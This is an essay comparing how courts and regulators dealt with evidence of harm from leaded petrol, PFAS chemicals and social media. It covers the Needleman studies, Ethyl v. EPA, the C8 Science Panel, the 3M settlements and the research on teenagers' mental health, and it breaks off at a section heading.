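Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician with training in psychiatry, looked for the milder damage. A blood test shows only recent exposure to lead, but teeth store it, and children lose their baby teeth at about the age they start school. According to The Pump Handle, a public health blog, he and his colleagues collected baby teeth from first and second graders in Chelsea and Somerville, Massachusetts, with their teachers' help.

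*Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979) compared 58 children whose teeth had high levels of lead with 100 whose teeth had low levels, none of them diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test and did worse on tests of attention and speech. The researchers examined 39 other variables and found none that explained the difference. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth the researchers had analysed, and the more lead a child's teeth contained, the more problems the teachers reported. The US government helped pay for the study.

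Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had herself reported a link between lead and lower IQ, criticised Needleman's study in 1981 and soon afterwards received a grant from the lead industry's research organisation. EPA's scientific advisers asked for new analyses of the data, and these confirmed the link. In 1990 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, examined Needleman's printouts as witnesses for companies in a pollution suit in Utah. They then wrote a document accusing him of unscientific conduct. A lawyer whose firm had represented Ethyl and DuPont sent it to the National Institutes of Health.

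Needleman (1992) gives his own account in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*. The two psychologists said he had selected children in a biased way, failed to control for other causes, and run so many tests that some were bound to look positive by chance. Scientists usually debate such criticisms in journals. At the open hearing Needleman demanded, Scarr agreed that she had suspicions but no specific charge of misconduct. In May 1992 a board at the University of Pittsburgh unanimously cleared him.

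A federal investigation also cleared Needleman of misconduct in 1994, but less completely. Sklaroff (1994), in *Health Column*, reports that the investigators said he had misrepresented his research methods and plotted some graphs wrongly, and told him to publish corrections. His critics had therefore found real faults. But according to Needleman, other researchers had replicated his result more than twelve times by 1992. Those replications are better evidence for the result than either verdict on his conduct.

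### Why exhaust produced so few lawsuits

Suppose a girl grew up beside a busy road in 1970 and later wanted to sue over the lead in her blood. She might also have swallowed lead in food and flakes of old paint. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), Judge Skelly Wright explained that lead from every source is "essentially fungible" once it reaches the bloodstream. Petrol supplied about 90% of the lead in the air, but in an experiment that separately tracked the lead from one man's food and air, the air accounted for only 28% of the lead in his blood.

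Proving that lead had harmed this particular girl would be even harder. Suppose that lead lowers every exposed child's IQ by 4.5 points, and that scores otherwise have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About 2.3% of children would score below 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability, without lead, and about 4.5% would with it. The relative risk is 1.96, so the probability that lead put any one of the children scoring below 70 there is 49%, and she would lose because she needs more than 50%. A boy who scores 105.5 instead of 110 has lost just as many points, but nobody can know what he would have scored without lead.

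She would also have to name a defendant. Exhaust from every brand of petrol mixes above the road, so she could not trace her lead to one refiner. A court could have divided the damages among the few additive makers by market share, but courts mostly refused to do this even for paint. Claims Journal (2007) reports that Renita Jackson lost her lead-paint case in Ohio because she could not identify the manufacturer. The fuel companies would also have had a state-of-the-art defence, supported by Kehoe's research and the 1926 report. General Motors and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl by 1962, three years before Patterson's paper, according to Type Investigations (2000).

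Very few people seem to have sued over leaded fuel. In Maryland, lawyers for six children with lead poisoning named Ethyl, DuPont and PPG in a suit that was mainly about paint. Painting & Coating Industry's *Judge Dismisses Claims in Lead-Paint Lawsuit* (2002) reports that the judge dismissed the counts against all three, but does not give his reasons. Ethyl was known for fuel additives, not paint, so the counts against it presumably concerned petrol.

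Paint makers won most of their cases too, but not in California. Santa Clara County sued them in 2000, and other cities and counties joined the suit. The plaintiffs relied on public nuisance, so they had to show that the companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous, but did not have to prove which company's paint had poisoned which child. In 2017 a state appeal court upheld a judgment against three companies but limited it to homes built before 1951. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, which went towards removing the hazard rather than compensating the children it had harmed.

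A city could have brought the same claim over the lead that exhaust left in its soil, but it would have struggled to prove that the fuel makers knew of the harm. The paint makers had advertised a product they knew was poisoning children, whereas the fuel makers had forty years of studies indicating that the public was safe. Paying for reassuring research can therefore protect a company even if it believes the findings.

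### What "will endanger" means

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare", without having to trace one child's lead to one company. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* reports that a congressman assured a colleague that the government could now, for the first time, order lead out of petrol. In November 1973 EPA told refiners to cut the average lead content to 0.5 grams per gallon over five years, because exhaust posed "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children.

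The additive makers and refiners sued, and a three-judge panel struck down the rule by two votes to one. The full federal appeal court in Washington then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four on 19 March 1976. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Wright answered for the majority that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. Another part of the Act let EPA list a pollutant only if it had an "adverse effect" on health, so Congress had explicitly required actual harm where it wanted to. The House had also passed a version that required specific findings from scientific evidence, but Congress dropped that requirement from the final law.

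Ethyl's fallback was that harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected this as well, because danger depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity. If *p* is the probability and *H* the severity, his test amounts to this:

**EPA may act when *p* × *H* is large enough, so the probability it needs falls as *H* rises.**

If the probability of harm is multiplied by the number of people harmed, a 1% chance of harming a million children is as serious as a 50% chance of harming 20,000. A civil jury cannot reason this way, however terrible the injury. Wright said that EPA could act on a "significant" risk of widespread lead poisoning but not on "hunches or wild guesses", and he did not specify how large the product had to be.

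Ethyl also argued that EPA could act against lead from petrol only if that lead was dangerous "in and of itself". Wright imagined a child with 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood from the air and another 30 from food. Neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the combined 60 would be. Under Ethyl's argument, EPA could not act against either source. Wright compared this to asking how much harm the fifteenth sleeping pill does to someone who has already swallowed fourteen.

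The evidence was weaker than the result might suggest. A study in Newark had found more lead in children who lived within 100 feet of busy roads. But the experiment that separated lead in food from lead in air had only two subjects, and the results for the second were preliminary. Wright accepted this experiment but discounted a study by an Ethyl scientist, partly because it covered only eight children. He could do so because he had to decide only whether EPA had a rational basis for its choice, not who was right, and the experiment merely supported calculations the agency had made in other ways.

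Two judges in the majority disagreed about how closely a court should examine such evidence. Chief Judge Bazelon distrusted scientific review by "technically illiterate judges" and wanted courts to concentrate on fair procedures. Judge Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough to tell whether an agency is being reasonable. Trial judges who doubt a claimant's expert and exclude the testimony weaken the injured person's case, but in *Ethyl* the judges' restraint helped the agency trying to prevent the injury.

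Judge MacKinnon dissented. He agreed that EPA could act before harm occurred, but wanted the danger to have "a rational, demonstrable basis in fact", and he thought the majority had given the agency too much freedom to speculate. He also blamed an earlier court order for leaving the public no time to comment on the latest evidence. The order had given EPA 30 days to finish a rule it had been considering for almost three years, and he would have sent the rule back. Judge Wilkey, joined by two others, would have given EPA even less discretion and found more faults in its evidence.

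In 1977 Congress sided with the majority. It replaced "will endanger" with "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger", which confirmed that EPA could act on a risk. It also let EPA act against emissions that "cause, or contribute to" dangerous pollution, which confirmed that the agency could consider one source's emissions together with those from other sources.

Lead disappeared from petrol partly because of the health rule and partly because it ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean other pollutants out of exhaust. From 1975 most new American cars had a converter and needed unleaded fuel. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* treats this as the main reason for the change. The average blood lead level in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s. No country now sells leaded petrol for cars, according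 to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

### The ruling and greenhouse gases

The 1977 wording also governs EPA's power over other pollution from vehicles. Campaigners saw early that it could be used to address climate change, and a court brief published by NRDC, an environmental group, cites *Ethyl* throughout. In 2009 EPA found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. The same appeal court upheld that finding in 2012, relying on *Ethyl* to hold that the agency did not need step-by-step proof of cause and effect.

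EPA proposed withdrawing the finding in 2025 and did so on 12 February 2026. States including Massachusetts and California challenged the withdrawal, and their case was still pending on 19 November (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). Health and environmental groups also complain that EPA did not follow proper procedures (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

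EPA has mostly avoided challenging *Ethyl* directly. Its 2025 proposal to withdraw the endangerment finding argued that the Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. The proposal also cited a draft report by scientists who doubt that climate change is as dangerous as most of their colleagues think. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), who supports the withdrawal, quotes a motion in which the challengers say that EPA dropped that report from the final rule. EPA argued from a new analysis that limiting vehicle emissions would be "futile".

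The futility argument resembles Ethyl's claim that EPA could regulate its lead only if that lead was dangerous by itself. If EPA is allowed to ignore any source too small to change the climate alone, it could end up ignoring all of them. The comparison is inexact because petrol produced nine-tenths of the lead in American air, so removing lead from petrol was sure to help, while American vehicles produce only a few per cent of the world's greenhouse gases.

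No court has rejected the view that a significant risk is enough to justify regulation. But Wright supported that view partly by deferring to EPA's interpretation of the Act, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way. The 1977 wording reduces this problem. Deference on the science also helps challengers less now than it helped EPA in 1976, because an agency that decides not to regulate can ask for it too.

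### The four dates

| Event | Leaded fuel and harm to the public |
|---|---|
| First credible public warning | 1925 |
| First internal knowledge | Not established |
| First lawsuit | 2002 at the latest |
| First lasting payment | None |

Henderson and Hamilton based their 1925 warning on workers' deaths and the known toxicity of lead, but they had no studies of the public. If a credible warning requires such studies, it dates from 1965 or 1979 instead. The companies knew by 1924 that the additive could kill the men who made it, but no document discussed here shows that they knew exhaust was harming the public. No maker of leaded fuel appears to have paid a member of the public for harm from exhaust, through a settlement or a judgment.

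## PFAS: hazards known inside the company and untested outside it

Patterson and Needleman could test and dispute Kehoe's reassuring figures on lead because he published them. Critics of PFAS had much less information, because for decades most of the evidence of danger was in the files of 3M and DuPont. The people who drank PFAS in their tap water had never heard of the chemicals.

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. These bonds help the chemicals resist heat, oil and water, which makes them useful in non-stick pans, stain-proof carpets and firefighting foam. The bonds also stop the chemicals from breaking down, so PFAS build up in soil, water and blood. Most of the lawsuits concern two of these chemicals, PFOA and PFOS. DuPont used PFOA, which it called C8 after its eight carbon atoms, to make Teflon. 3M used PFOS in foam and based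 its Scotchgard fabric treatment on related chemicals.

### What 3M and DuPont knew

DuPont began buying PFOA from 3M in 1951 for its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. By 1961, DuPont's toxicologists had found that the chemical enlarged the livers of laboratory animals. In 1975, two university scientists who had detected an unexplained fluorine compound in blood-bank samples asked 3M whether its products might be the source. 3M's staff said they did not know, but the company soon found PFAS in its own workers' blood. In 1978, monkeys given large doses of PFOS in a 3M study died within three weeks.

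In 1981 3M told DuPont that PFOA seemed to cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont moved women out of the Teflon unit and checked seven babies born to workers there, finding that two had eye or face defects. Seven births are too few to prove anything, and later animal tests did not confirm the rat result. But DuPont told neither the public nor the regulator, even though it had taken the danger seriously enough to move the women.

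DuPont also knew that PFOA had left the plant. In 1984 its employees collected tap water from nearby towns and found the chemical in it. Managers met that May and decided to keep using PFOA, although they predicted in their notes that the company's lawyers and doctors would want to eliminate it. In 1991 DuPont set itself a limit of one part per billion in drinking water and found about three times that in one local supply. By then rats exposed to PFOA had developed testicular tumours.

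The companies published some of their research, including a 1993 study of deaths among 3M workers. But few outside scientists had a reason to read it, because they did not know the public was drinking the chemical. 3M and DuPont did not need to manufacture doubt, because there was no open dispute.

### What the law let them sell

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling about 62,000 chemicals already in use, including PFOA, without testing them. The maker of a new chemical had to notify EPA and submit any safety data it had, but did not have to generate new data. EPA could order tests only after making formal findings about the chemical. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, cites figures showing that by 1983 EPA had required tests for only 4% of new chemicals, and that about 17% of makers' notices contained any information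 on long-term effects. Congress strengthened the law in 2016.

The Act did require companies to report evidence of a substantial risk, but a company that had never tested its workers or the water would have had nothing to report. In 2004 EPA accused DuPont of withholding the 1981 findings on pregnant workers and the results of its water tests. DuPont settled the following year for $16.5 million and admitted no liability.

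### Wagner's case against ignorance

Geistfeld accepted that the burden of proof discourages companies from producing evidence that may help claimants. Wagner thinks this is a reason to change the law. She separates questions that science cannot yet answer, such as exactly what a tumour in a rat means for people, from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Courts hold both kinds of unanswered question against the claimant, so a company that does no research gets what she calls "immunity for ignorance".

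Suppose the solvent maker thinks there is a 20% chance that its product causes cancer, and that proof would cost it $500 million in claims. A $2 million study would settle the question. If the company does not fund the study, there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover a real hazard.

**Expected cost of testing = $2 million + (0.2 × $500 million) = $102 million**

**Expected cost of not testing = 0.2 × 0.1 × $500 million = $10 million**

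A company has more reason to test a product before its first sale than after, because it can still drop a dangerous product before anyone is hurt. Its incentive to stay ignorant is strongest once the product has been on sale for years.

Wagner writes that it would be surprising if manufacturers ever volunteered for long-term safety research under these rules. 3M and DuPont did a good deal of this research on PFAS, which her argument doesn't readily explain. Companies have other reasons to test, such as protecting their workers, and some courts accept a state-of-the-art defence from a maker that did thorough research. Wagner replies that this reward is unreliable. Her argument explains the companies' secrecy better than it explains their research, because the same rules that discourage testing also encourage companies to hide bad results.

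Requiring companies to test their chemicals also raises practical objections. When Wagner wrote, a government cancer study in animals took six to eight years, and many of the chemicals that companies would have to test are presumably harmless. A judge would have to decide how much testing was enough, and competitors who sold the same chemical would get the results for free. These are good reasons not to demand every test for every product, but they are weaker for a chemical that stays in the blood for years and that the company using it has already found in the neighbours' water.

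### A farmer's cattle and a town's water

Wilbur Tennant raised cattle beside a DuPont landfill outside Parkersburg. Foam appeared in the creek, and by his count more than 150 of his animals wasted away and died. He sued DuPont in 1999. *Current Trends in Toxics Litigation* (Diedrich, Von Rotz and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first lawsuit over PFAS contamination. A team of veterinarians chosen by DuPont and EPA blamed the deaths on poor husbandry.

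Tennant's lawyer, Robert Bilott, usually defended chemical companies. He noticed a mention of PFOA in a DuPont document, found almost nothing published about it, and got a court order for the company's files, which ran to about 110,000 pages. The company's own research gave Tennant a case, as Wagner would have predicted. In March 2001 Bilott sent EPA a long letter setting out what he had found, and DuPont settled with Tennant the same year.

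Bilott and other lawyers then sued for the people who drank the water. *Leach v. DuPont*, filed in August 2001, became a class action for about 70,000 residents of six water districts in West Virginia and Ohio. Most of them were not ill. West Virginia's highest court had ruled in 1999 that people exposed to a dangerous substance could claim the cost of medical tests before they had any disease, so the class had to prove only that PFOA raised the risk of disease, not that it had made anyone sick. But there were hardly any public studies of exposed people.

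### The C8 Science Panel

DuPont and the class reached an unusual settlement, which a state court approved in February 2005. They agreed on three independent epidemiologists, paid by DuPont, who would decide whether each disease had a "probable link" to PFOA, meaning that a link among class members was more likely than not.

The panel's findings bound both sides. If the panel linked the chemical to a disease, DuPont could not dispute general causation when a class member sued over that disease, although it could still argue that something else had caused the claimant's illness. If the panel found no link, class members permanently lost the right to sue over that disease. No one could bring an injury claim until the panel had finished.

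DuPont also paid the class $70 million, which the class's lawyers used mainly to collect data. Residents received $400 each for giving blood and answering questions about their health, and 69,030 people took part in 2005 and 2006. Their median level of PFOA was about 28 parts per billion, roughly seven times the national figure. The panel estimated each person's past exposure from the plant's emissions, the movement of air and groundwater, and home addresses. It compared disease rates at different levels of exposure.

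The C8 Science Panel found its first probable link, between PFOA and high blood pressure in pregnancy, in December 2011. Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) added kidney and testicular cancer but none of the 19 other cancers considered. By the end of October 2012 the panel had also found probable links between PFOA and thyroid disease, high cholesterol and ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. It found no probable link with many other conditions, including stroke, Parkinson's disease and adult-onset diabetes.

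About 3,500 people then sued, and a federal judge in Ohio oversaw their cases. Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler's *The C8 Science Panel*, a page by some of the class's lawyers, explains that DuPont had to concede at these trials that PFOA can cause the six diseases. DuPont argued that each claimant still had to show that her own dose was large enough to cause her disease. The judge rejected this argument because the settlement covered everyone who had drunk water with at least 0.05 parts per billion of PFOA for a year. The argument was scientifically reasonable, since the panel had found that risk rose with exposure, but DuPont had given it up in the settlement.

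In October 2015 a jury awarded Carla Bartlett $1.6 million for kidney cancer, which DuPont had blamed on her weight. Two men with testicular cancer won $5.6 million and $12.5 million over the next fifteen months. In February 2017 DuPont and Chemours, a company it had spun off, settled the remaining cases for $671 million. *Forever Chemicals and Tort Law* (Lee, 2025) gives the settlement as $921 million, which appears to include $250 million that the two companies had agreed to split for future PFOA costs.

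### Was the panel worth the wait?

The panel worked well as a way to settle general causation once. Thousands of claimants did not have to hire rival epidemiologists, and no judge had to decide which of them a jury could hear. But the claimants also accepted a risk. Someone with pancreatic cancer lost her claim permanently, even if better studies later linked the disease to PFOA, and a mistake by the panel would have affected everyone with that disease in the same way.

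The panel did not settle specific causation. In a 2013 paper, panel member Kyle Steenland and two colleagues reported that kidney cancer was about 1.6 times as common among the most exposed quarter of the people they studied as among the least exposed quarter, and testicular cancer about 3.2 times as common. Under the formula many courts use, the probability of causation is then 37% for kidney cancer and 68% for testicular cancer. Both probabilities may be too low, because the least exposed quarter had also drunk some PFOA. Still, Bartlett needed more than the group statistics to win.

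The panel issued its last findings more than seven and a half years after the court approved the settlement, and most of the injured waited over four more years for payment. Some class members died in the meantime. DuPont did have to filter the water while the panel worked, which reduced further exposure. Kuh, Edwards and McDonald (2021), in *Scientific Gerrymandering & Bifurcation*, argue that a company that slows research on its product wrongs exposed people even if the product turns out to be harmless, because it prolongs their fear. On that view, the wait in Parkersburg began in 1984, when DuPont could have told its neighbours about the water and let researchers study their health.

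The panel's work would be hard to repeat for most PFAS. The panel studied a single chemical from one main source in an unusually exposed population, and the defendant was willing to pay.

### When nobody can tell whose chemical it is

Kevin Hardwick, an Ohio firefighter for about forty years, had five kinds of PFAS in his blood but no related illness. In 2018 he sued 3M, DuPont and eight other companies. Instead of damages, he asked for medical monitoring and a science panel to study the whole family of chemicals. In 2022 a judge let him represent anyone in Ohio with a trace of PFOA and one other PFAS in their blood, which meant nearly all of the state's 11.8 million people.

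The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ended *Hardwick v. 3M* in 2023. Judge Kethledge wrote that "seldom is so ambitious a case filed on so slight a basis." To bring a federal suit, a claimant must plausibly connect his injury to each defendant's conduct. Hardwick did not know who had made the five chemicals in his blood, and his complaint did not distinguish among thousands of PFAS or among the ten companies he sued.

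The ruling is hard to fault given the complaint Hardwick filed. A company that never made any of the five chemicals should not have to pay for research on them. But the more companies that contaminate people's blood, the harder it becomes to sue any of them, and people in Hardwick's position can rarely trace the chemicals in their blood to a manufacturer without the manufacturers' records.

English courts are more generous to claimants when pollution comes from several sources. Lee explains that a polluter can be liable for a material contribution to the damage even if the other polluters would have caused it anyway. The UK Supreme Court has compared this to twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough, where each of the twenty is still a cause. A PFAS maker could not escape a claim over a contaminated well just by showing that another factory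 upstream had contaminated it too.

Disease is much harder to prove in England. In *Holmes v Poeton*, a worker blamed his Parkinson's disease on a degreasing solvent. The Court of Appeal accepted that the solvent was a risk factor and that rodent studies suggested a plausible mechanism, but held that this did not prove general causation, meaning that the solvent can cause Parkinson's. Lee thinks even a doubled risk would probably not be enough by itself to prove specific causation, meaning that the exposure caused a particular claimant's disease. She knows of no claims in Europe for diseases caused by PFAS, and expects claimants to sue mainly over property.

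Sweden's Supreme Court treated raised PFAS levels in the blood as a personal injury in themselves, so residents who had drunk contaminated water did not have to prove that it had made them ill or would do so. Lee worries that elsewhere the law will protect land better than people's bodies. Her concern is fair, though the Swedish approach also makes water suppliers liable to people who may never become sick.

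### The firefighting-foam cases

Most American PFAS claims are now part of a multidistrict litigation in South Carolina over firefighting foam, which contaminated groundwater around airports and military bases. The foam makers argued that they were immune because they had followed military specifications. In 2022 Judge Richard Gergel refused to dismiss the claims for that reason, partly because a jury might find that the companies knew of dangers they had not disclosed to the government.

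Water suppliers were the first large group to settle. They could measure PFAS in their wells and calculate the cost of filtering it out, and they did not have to prove that anyone was ill. In 2023, as a bellwether trial was about to start, 3M agreed to pay up to $12.5 billion, and DuPont and related companies agreed to pay about $1.2 billion. 3M (2024) announced that the court had given final approval and that payments would run until 2036. Diedrich and colleagues report that more than 11,000 water systems joined, or nearly 90% of those eligible, but that the money will cover only a small part of their costs.

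New Jersey sued outside the MDL over pollution from a DuPont plant and other sites. In May 2025 3M settled with the state for up to $450 million over 25 years. 3M (2025) expected to record a charge of about $285 million, partly because payments due as late as 2050 are worth less today. In August DuPont and related companies agreed to pay $875 million over 25 years and to set aside up to $1.2 billion to clean up four sites, with a reserve of $475 million in case they fail to. One county objected that the 3M settlement was too small. Law360's *Judge Poised To OK NJ's $3B PFAS Deals With 3M, DuPont* reports that a federal judge has signalled she will approve both agreements.

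People with diseases have waited longest. The first injury trial, on kidney and testicular cancer, was due in October 2025 but did not go ahead. 3M announced on 3 November 2026 that it would pay up to $7.35 billion over nine years to settle injury claims. Claims Journal's *3M Commits Nearly $7.4 Billion to Settle PFAS-Related Claims* (2026) reports that this should resolve almost all of the 115,000 to 120,000 claims against the company. 3M will pay $50 million in 2026 and nothing in 2027. *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'* (Boone, 2026) reports that 3M admitted no liability and can cancel the agreement if too few claimants join.

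MPR News' *3M to pay $7B to settle claims over 'forever chemicals'* (2026) reports that $680 million of 3M's settlement is for future claims. The rest comes to about $56,000 each for 120,000 people, before lawyers' fees. The 2017 Parkersburg settlement averaged about $190,000 per person. The comparison is rough, because the mix of diseases differs and foam claimants may also collect from other makers. But the defendant in the Parkersburg cases could not contest general causation, whereas 3M could in the foam cases.

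Some claims have failed for more ordinary reasons. *No medical records, no case* (Fisher, 2026) reports that in November the judge ordered the dismissal of more than 400 cases because the claimants had not produced medical records.

### Where the science is still disputed

Lawyers for the foam claimants have concentrated on kidney, testicular, liver and thyroid cancer, thyroid disease and ulcerative colitis. The C8 panel found no probable link between PFOA and either liver or thyroid cancer. Because the panel studied only PFOA and 3M's foam contained PFOS, its negative findings do not rule out a link between the foam and those two cancers, and claimants cannot assume that its positive findings apply to PFOS.

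A National Academies committee found sufficient evidence in 2022 of an association between PFAS and kidney cancer, but only limited evidence for testicular cancer, thyroid disease and ulcerative colitis. In 2023, the cancer agency IARC classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans, relying mostly on animal studies and biological mechanisms. It considered the evidence from people limited even for kidney and testicular cancer, and it rated PFOS only as possibly carcinogenic. The same year, researchers who tested stored blood from US Air Force servicemen linked testicular cancer more clearly to PFOS than to PFOA.

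Many studies have found higher cholesterol in people with more PFOA in their blood, and the National Academies committee accepted the association. But when doctors gave cancer patients very large doses of PFOA as an experimental treatment, the patients' cholesterol fell. PFOA may act differently at low doses, or something else, such as diet or the way the body handles fats, may raise both cholesterol and PFOA levels.

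For most other PFAS, scientists have too little evidence to disagree about. Lee points out that manufacturers replaced PFOA and PFOS with chemicals that researchers understand less well. Someone who falls ill after drinking one of the replacements is in roughly the same position as Tennant was in 1999. The European Union is considering a restriction on the whole family partly because of this lack of evidence.

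### The four dates

| Event | PFAS |
|---|---|
| First credible public warning | 2000 for PFOS, 2001 for PFOA |
| First internal knowledge | 1961 for harm to animals |
| First lawsuit | 1999 for cattle, 2001 for people |
| First lasting payment | 2001 for cattle, 2017 at the latest for human disease |

In May 2000, when 3M said it would stop making PFOS, EPA warned that the chemical could threaten human health in the long term. Bilott's letter warning about PFOA followed ten months later. An enlarged liver in a rat is weak evidence of cancer in people, so a stricter test would date the companies' knowledge to the late 1980s or early 1990s, when they had evidence of tumours. Even by that test, they knew about a decade before the public did. Tennant sued before either public warning, and his lawsuit led to the one about PFOA.

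## Social media: verdicts while researchers still disagree

Parents who worry about social media can read hundreds of published studies, while people who drank PFAS had almost none. But researchers still disagree about whether Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube harm children's mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided that two companies had harmed one young woman. Five months later Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay most American states about $17 billion.

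### Small averages

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in Britain and the United States. Researchers can measure "well-being" and "technology use" in many ways and report whichever combination suggests the most harm, so Orben and Przybylski tested thousands of combinations. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in well-being. Eating potatoes regularly had almost as strong a link with low well-being, and wearing glasses had a stronger one.

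Much of that analysis covered other technology, such as television. The correlation between hours spent on social media and well-being was −0.056, according to a report by the psychologist Jean Twenge that the Superior Court of California quotes. Those hours therefore explained about 0.3% of the variation in well-being, which is the square of the correlation. Orben and Przybylski thought this too small to matter. Twenge, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, points out that the correlation runs in the same direction as the correlations in other studies, with more hours associated with lower well-being.

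A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether phone use made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to their phones. Teenagers are also bad at estimating how many hours they spend on them, which can hide a real effect. An average doesn't show whether many children suffer a little or a few suffer a lot, and that difference matters a great deal in court.

Suppose that 10% of teenagers would be depressed without social media, and that using it lowers every teenager's mood by 0.06 standard deviations. About 11.1% would then be depressed. That is roughly 220,000 extra cases among 20 million teenagers, but the relative risk is only 1.11, and the probability of causation for any one depressed teenager is 10%. Suppose instead that social media lowers the mood of one teenager in twenty by a full standard deviation and does not affect the rest. The average fall is about the same, but 39%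 of the susceptible teenagers would be depressed. Their relative risk is 3.9 and the probability of causation is 74%, so a plaintiff who could prove she was one of them should win.

### The case for larger harm

Twenge works with large national surveys, including one of American 12th graders that has run every year since 1976. Loneliness and symptoms of depression rose suddenly in the early 2010s, as smartphones and social media spread, and she argues that no other explanation fits the timing nearly as well. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a similar case in his 2024 book *The Anxious Generation*. He thinks the harm is greatest for girls, and that studies of individuals miss part of it. If all of a girl's friends are online, quitting alone may leave her lonelier, even if the whole class would be happier without the apps.

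This would explain why the correlations are small, but it also makes the theory harder to test. A time series can show that two things rose together, but many other things changed in the same years. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, wrote that researchers had looked for large effects and found small or inconsistent ones, or none. Where studies did find a link over time, she said, poor mental health often came before heavier use.

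Facebook's opening to different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006 allows a better comparison. In 2022 the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' mental health before and after the site reached their college, using colleges that did not yet have it as a control. They found that mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Students did not choose when their college got access, so the result cannot be explained by unhappy students choosing to join. But the students were adults, and Facebook in those years had no "like" button and, for most of the period, no news feed. The study is evidence that a social network can do harm, but it provides little evidence about the features that plaintiffs now blame.

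### What happens when people stop

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gives up social media, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. The largest such experiment, published in 2025, involved about 35,000 adults before the 2020 American election. Some left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the control groups left for one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations more among people who left Facebook for six weeks than among their control group, and by 0.041 more for Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

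These results are good evidence of a small average effect on adults. They do not measure what years of use do to a twelve-year-old. Participants also know whether they have quit, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. This problem is much worse without a control group, as in another 2025 study in which 295 young adults chose to take a week off social media. Their depression scores fell by about a quarter, but some of them might have improved anyway.

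In 2020 Meta ran its own experiment, called Mercury. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta stopped the work and did not publish it. The company says the method was flawed, and participants' expectations could indeed have influenced their answers. But much of the published research has the same flaw, and Meta could have released the result with that caveat.

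In 2024, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and could not distinguish the average benefit of cutting social media use from zero. Twenge relies instead on experiments lasting at least two weeks, because these do show a benefit. Setting aside shorter experiments makes sense if heavy users feel worse for the first few days after cutting back, but it is less convincing if researchers choose the cut-off after seeing the results.

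### The newest studies and the official reviews

Researchers can also follow the same children for years. One American team reported in 2025 that when children aged 9 to 13 used social media more than they usually did, their symptoms of depression tended to rise the next year. Worse symptoms did not predict heavier use later, which counts against Odgers's explanation. But in a 2026 study of 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 around Manchester, heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression. Such studies can show which came first, but they can still miss something that causes both heavy use and depression, such as bullying or a parent's illness.

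A third team followed 4,285 American children and separated hours of use from addictive use, meaning that a child felt unable to stop or became distressed without the app. Total screen time did not predict suicidal thoughts or behaviour, but children whose addictive use was high or rising had two to three times the risk. This 2025 result is the most useful to plaintiffs because it exceeds the doubled risk that many courts look for. It is still an association, though, and children already heading for a crisis may become more dependent on their phones.

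In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that nobody had enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children. A National Academies committee concluded soon afterwards that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health "at the population level". The two reviews differ mostly over the burden of proof, because the Surgeon General wanted evidence of safety and the committee wanted evidence of harm.

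### Getting past Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents people from suing a platform as the publisher of what its users post. A girl who develops an eating disorder after seeing thousands of diet videos cannot sue YouTube for showing them. For years, courts dismissed most such lawsuits under Section 230 before considering the scientific evidence.

Plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by suing over the product's design. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Their sons had died in a high-speed car crash, and the parents said the filter had encouraged them to speed. The court allowed the claim because Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring anyone's posts.

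Thousands of families and school districts have since made the same kind of claim about features that keep children online. Their cases went to two judges, who treated some of those features differently. In the federal MDL in the Northern District of California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed claims over weak age checks, poor parental controls, missing tools for limiting screen time and obstacles to deleting an account. She ruled out claims over many other features, including endless feeds, the timing of notifications and the algorithms that promote compulsive use. In the California state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl let plaintiffs bring evidence about endless scrolling and notifications, as long as they did not blame the company for publishing particular posts.

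Kuhl's distinction is closer to what the plaintiffs say harmed them, but it is harder to apply because a recommendation algorithm is a design feature whose sole function is to choose content.

### Ten experts out of eleven

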